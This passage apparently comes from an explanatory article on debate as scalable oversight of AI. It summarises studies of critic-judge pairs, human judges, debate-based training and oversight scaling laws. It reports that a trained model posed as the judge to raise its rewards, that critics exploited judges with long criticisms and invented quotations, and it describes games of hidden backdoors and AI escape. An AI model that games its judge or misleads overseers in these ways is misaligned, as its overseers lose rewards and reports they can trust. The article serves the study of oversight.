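Debate helped the first three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were simpler, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. In all three of those pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

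Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the last two pairs, the critic had almost no such advantage. Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own checking when there was only a proposer, but with a critic it mostly summarised the two sides' arguments.

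The critic helps a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the first judge with a model as large as the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 with debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who solved the problem independently did not help the larger judge and made the smaller one worse. A single independent criticism seems to provide most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation.

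Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

Using this method above the human level presents a further difficulty. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge had become about as good as the critic. That is an improvement if the critic is reliable. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge, but this requires problems with known answers.

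Criticism may not be the best kind of help for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With one pair of consultants, this method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. With a second pair, the judge's ability had no clear effect.

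### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and a participant chose the one that seemed true. The researchers arranged for about half the participants in each condition to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

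After reading a debate, participants chose correctly 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent before. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, so the 57.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance.

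More confident people were more often correct. Of those who read a debate alone or before a discussion, 61 per cent chose correctly, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An examiner could therefore accept only confident verdicts, but these made up just 28 per cent of the total. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate made no further difference.

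Among AI judges of the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Both debaters were far more capable than Gemma, and one of them always had to defend a false statement. A judge that repeats arguments without checking them would be easy to mislead in these conditions, but the study did not establish that this caused Gemma's fall.

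### Rewarding a model with a weak judge's verdicts

Judging is harder when the verdicts are used to train the model, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including convincing wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with rewards from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

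Without a critic, the model soon learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its true accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with a peak of 72.6 without the critic, and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Staying accurate for longer matters more than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

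The critic learned to exploit the judge too. With no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which could also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. In another experiment, they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and letting the solver reply improved the results. Replies may therefore help more in training, or with very weak judges, than they did in Elasky's experiment.

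Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and model had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a superhuman machine might make different kinds of mistakes than their judge did. They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would be closer to their experiment.

### A widening gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also rated how well each model played each role in each game, then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

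The table shows their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
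| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has much the highest estimate, at 51.7 per cent, but this is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that acted at random would almost never win. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, though debate's levels off at about 50 per cent.

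Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate these figures for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 51 per cent overall. Adding steps makes the gap between successive models smaller but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers used the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the lines stay straight for stronger models.

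The games were simple, and the researchers told the models to behave badly instead of training them to, but the results are still informative. In the Debate game, better judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it from the Guard. How much general ability helps each side therefore depends on the task, so one figure for a 400-point gap cannot describe oversight in general.

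### Rankings from debates

A debate has a winner, so testers can also use debates to rank the debaters. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turned 50 multiple-choice questions into debates by removing the wrong options. One model receives the official answer and defends it. The other is told that this answer is wrong and must propose and defend a different one. A judge that doesn't know the official answer picks the winner or asks for another round. If the judge hasn't picked a winner after five rounds, the model defending the official answer wins. Each pair of models debates each question twice, so that each model defends the official answer once.

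Cao and Zhao had seven models judge separate tournaments between the same four debaters. Each row of the table gives one debater's wins, with a column for each judge.

| Debater | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-4o mini | Judge: Mixtral 8×7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the questions | Judge: Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 209 | 215 | 233 | 202 | 167 | 169 | 150 |
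| GPT-4o mini | 176 | 191 | 192 | 190 | 162 | 167 | 151 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 122 | 126 | 114 | 127 | 144 | 147 | 150 |
| Mistral 7B | 93 | 68 | 61 | 81 | 127 | 117 | 149 |

The first six judges all ranked the debaters in the same order. Mistral 7B repeatedly failed to give verdicts in the required format, so the defender won by default. Cao and Zhao conclude that weaker judges can reliably rank stronger debaters, and that debates could assess superintelligent models because the method has no fixed maximum score.

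Six judges could agree on a wrong ranking if, for example, they all preferred longer speeches. Independent evidence supports this ranking, since the four debaters had answered 70, 62, 38 and 34 per cent of the same questions correctly. But the large gap between the second and third models makes much of the order easy to get right. The two Llama judges put the top two models only five and two wins apart, out of 300 debates for each model, so chance could easily have reversed the order of those two models.

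The method does have an advantage over ordinary tests, in that memorising the answers did not make Llama 3.1 8B better at arguing for them. Training the model on the test questions raised its accuracy from 50 to 82 per cent, but the trained version won only 46 of 100 debates against the original.

### A right verdict and a right ranking

A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems needs to know which is more often right. It may be able to find out with a much worse judge than it would need to tell whether a single diagnosis is correct before acting on it.

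Suppose system A answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and system B answers 80 per cent. A judge reaches the right verdict 60 per cent of the time, whichever system gave the answer and whether or not the answer is correct. The judge will accept 58 per cent of A's answers and 56 per cent of B's, so A comes out ahead on average. By Miller's formula, detecting that difference reliably takes about 9,600 questions. With that many questions, the ranking would probably be right, though the judge's verdict on any single answer would be little better than a guess.

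The opposite can also happen, as in the earlier example, where a few errors in the answer key put the weaker system first. A more persuasive system could cause such errors even in a judge who is right about nearly every answer.

In Cao and Zhao's tournament, a perfect judge would not separate the four models. The defender always has the official answer, so if these answers are correct and the judge always recognises them, the defender wins every debate. Each model defends in 150 debates and attacks in 150, so each would win exactly 150. The Mistral 7B judge came very close to this result, although it did not assess the arguments. Differences between the models' totals under the other six judges therefore come entirely from debates in which the judge chose a wrong answer. A high total means that a model was good at getting wrong answers accepted, at preventing its rivals from doing so, or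 both.

Those skills probably require some understanding of the subject, which would explain why the order matched the models' accuracy. But a model could also move up the table by becoming more deceptive. Elasky's format avoids this problem because each model proposes its own solution, and a perfect judge would accept every correct solution and reject the rest. Each model's score would then be its ordinary accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.
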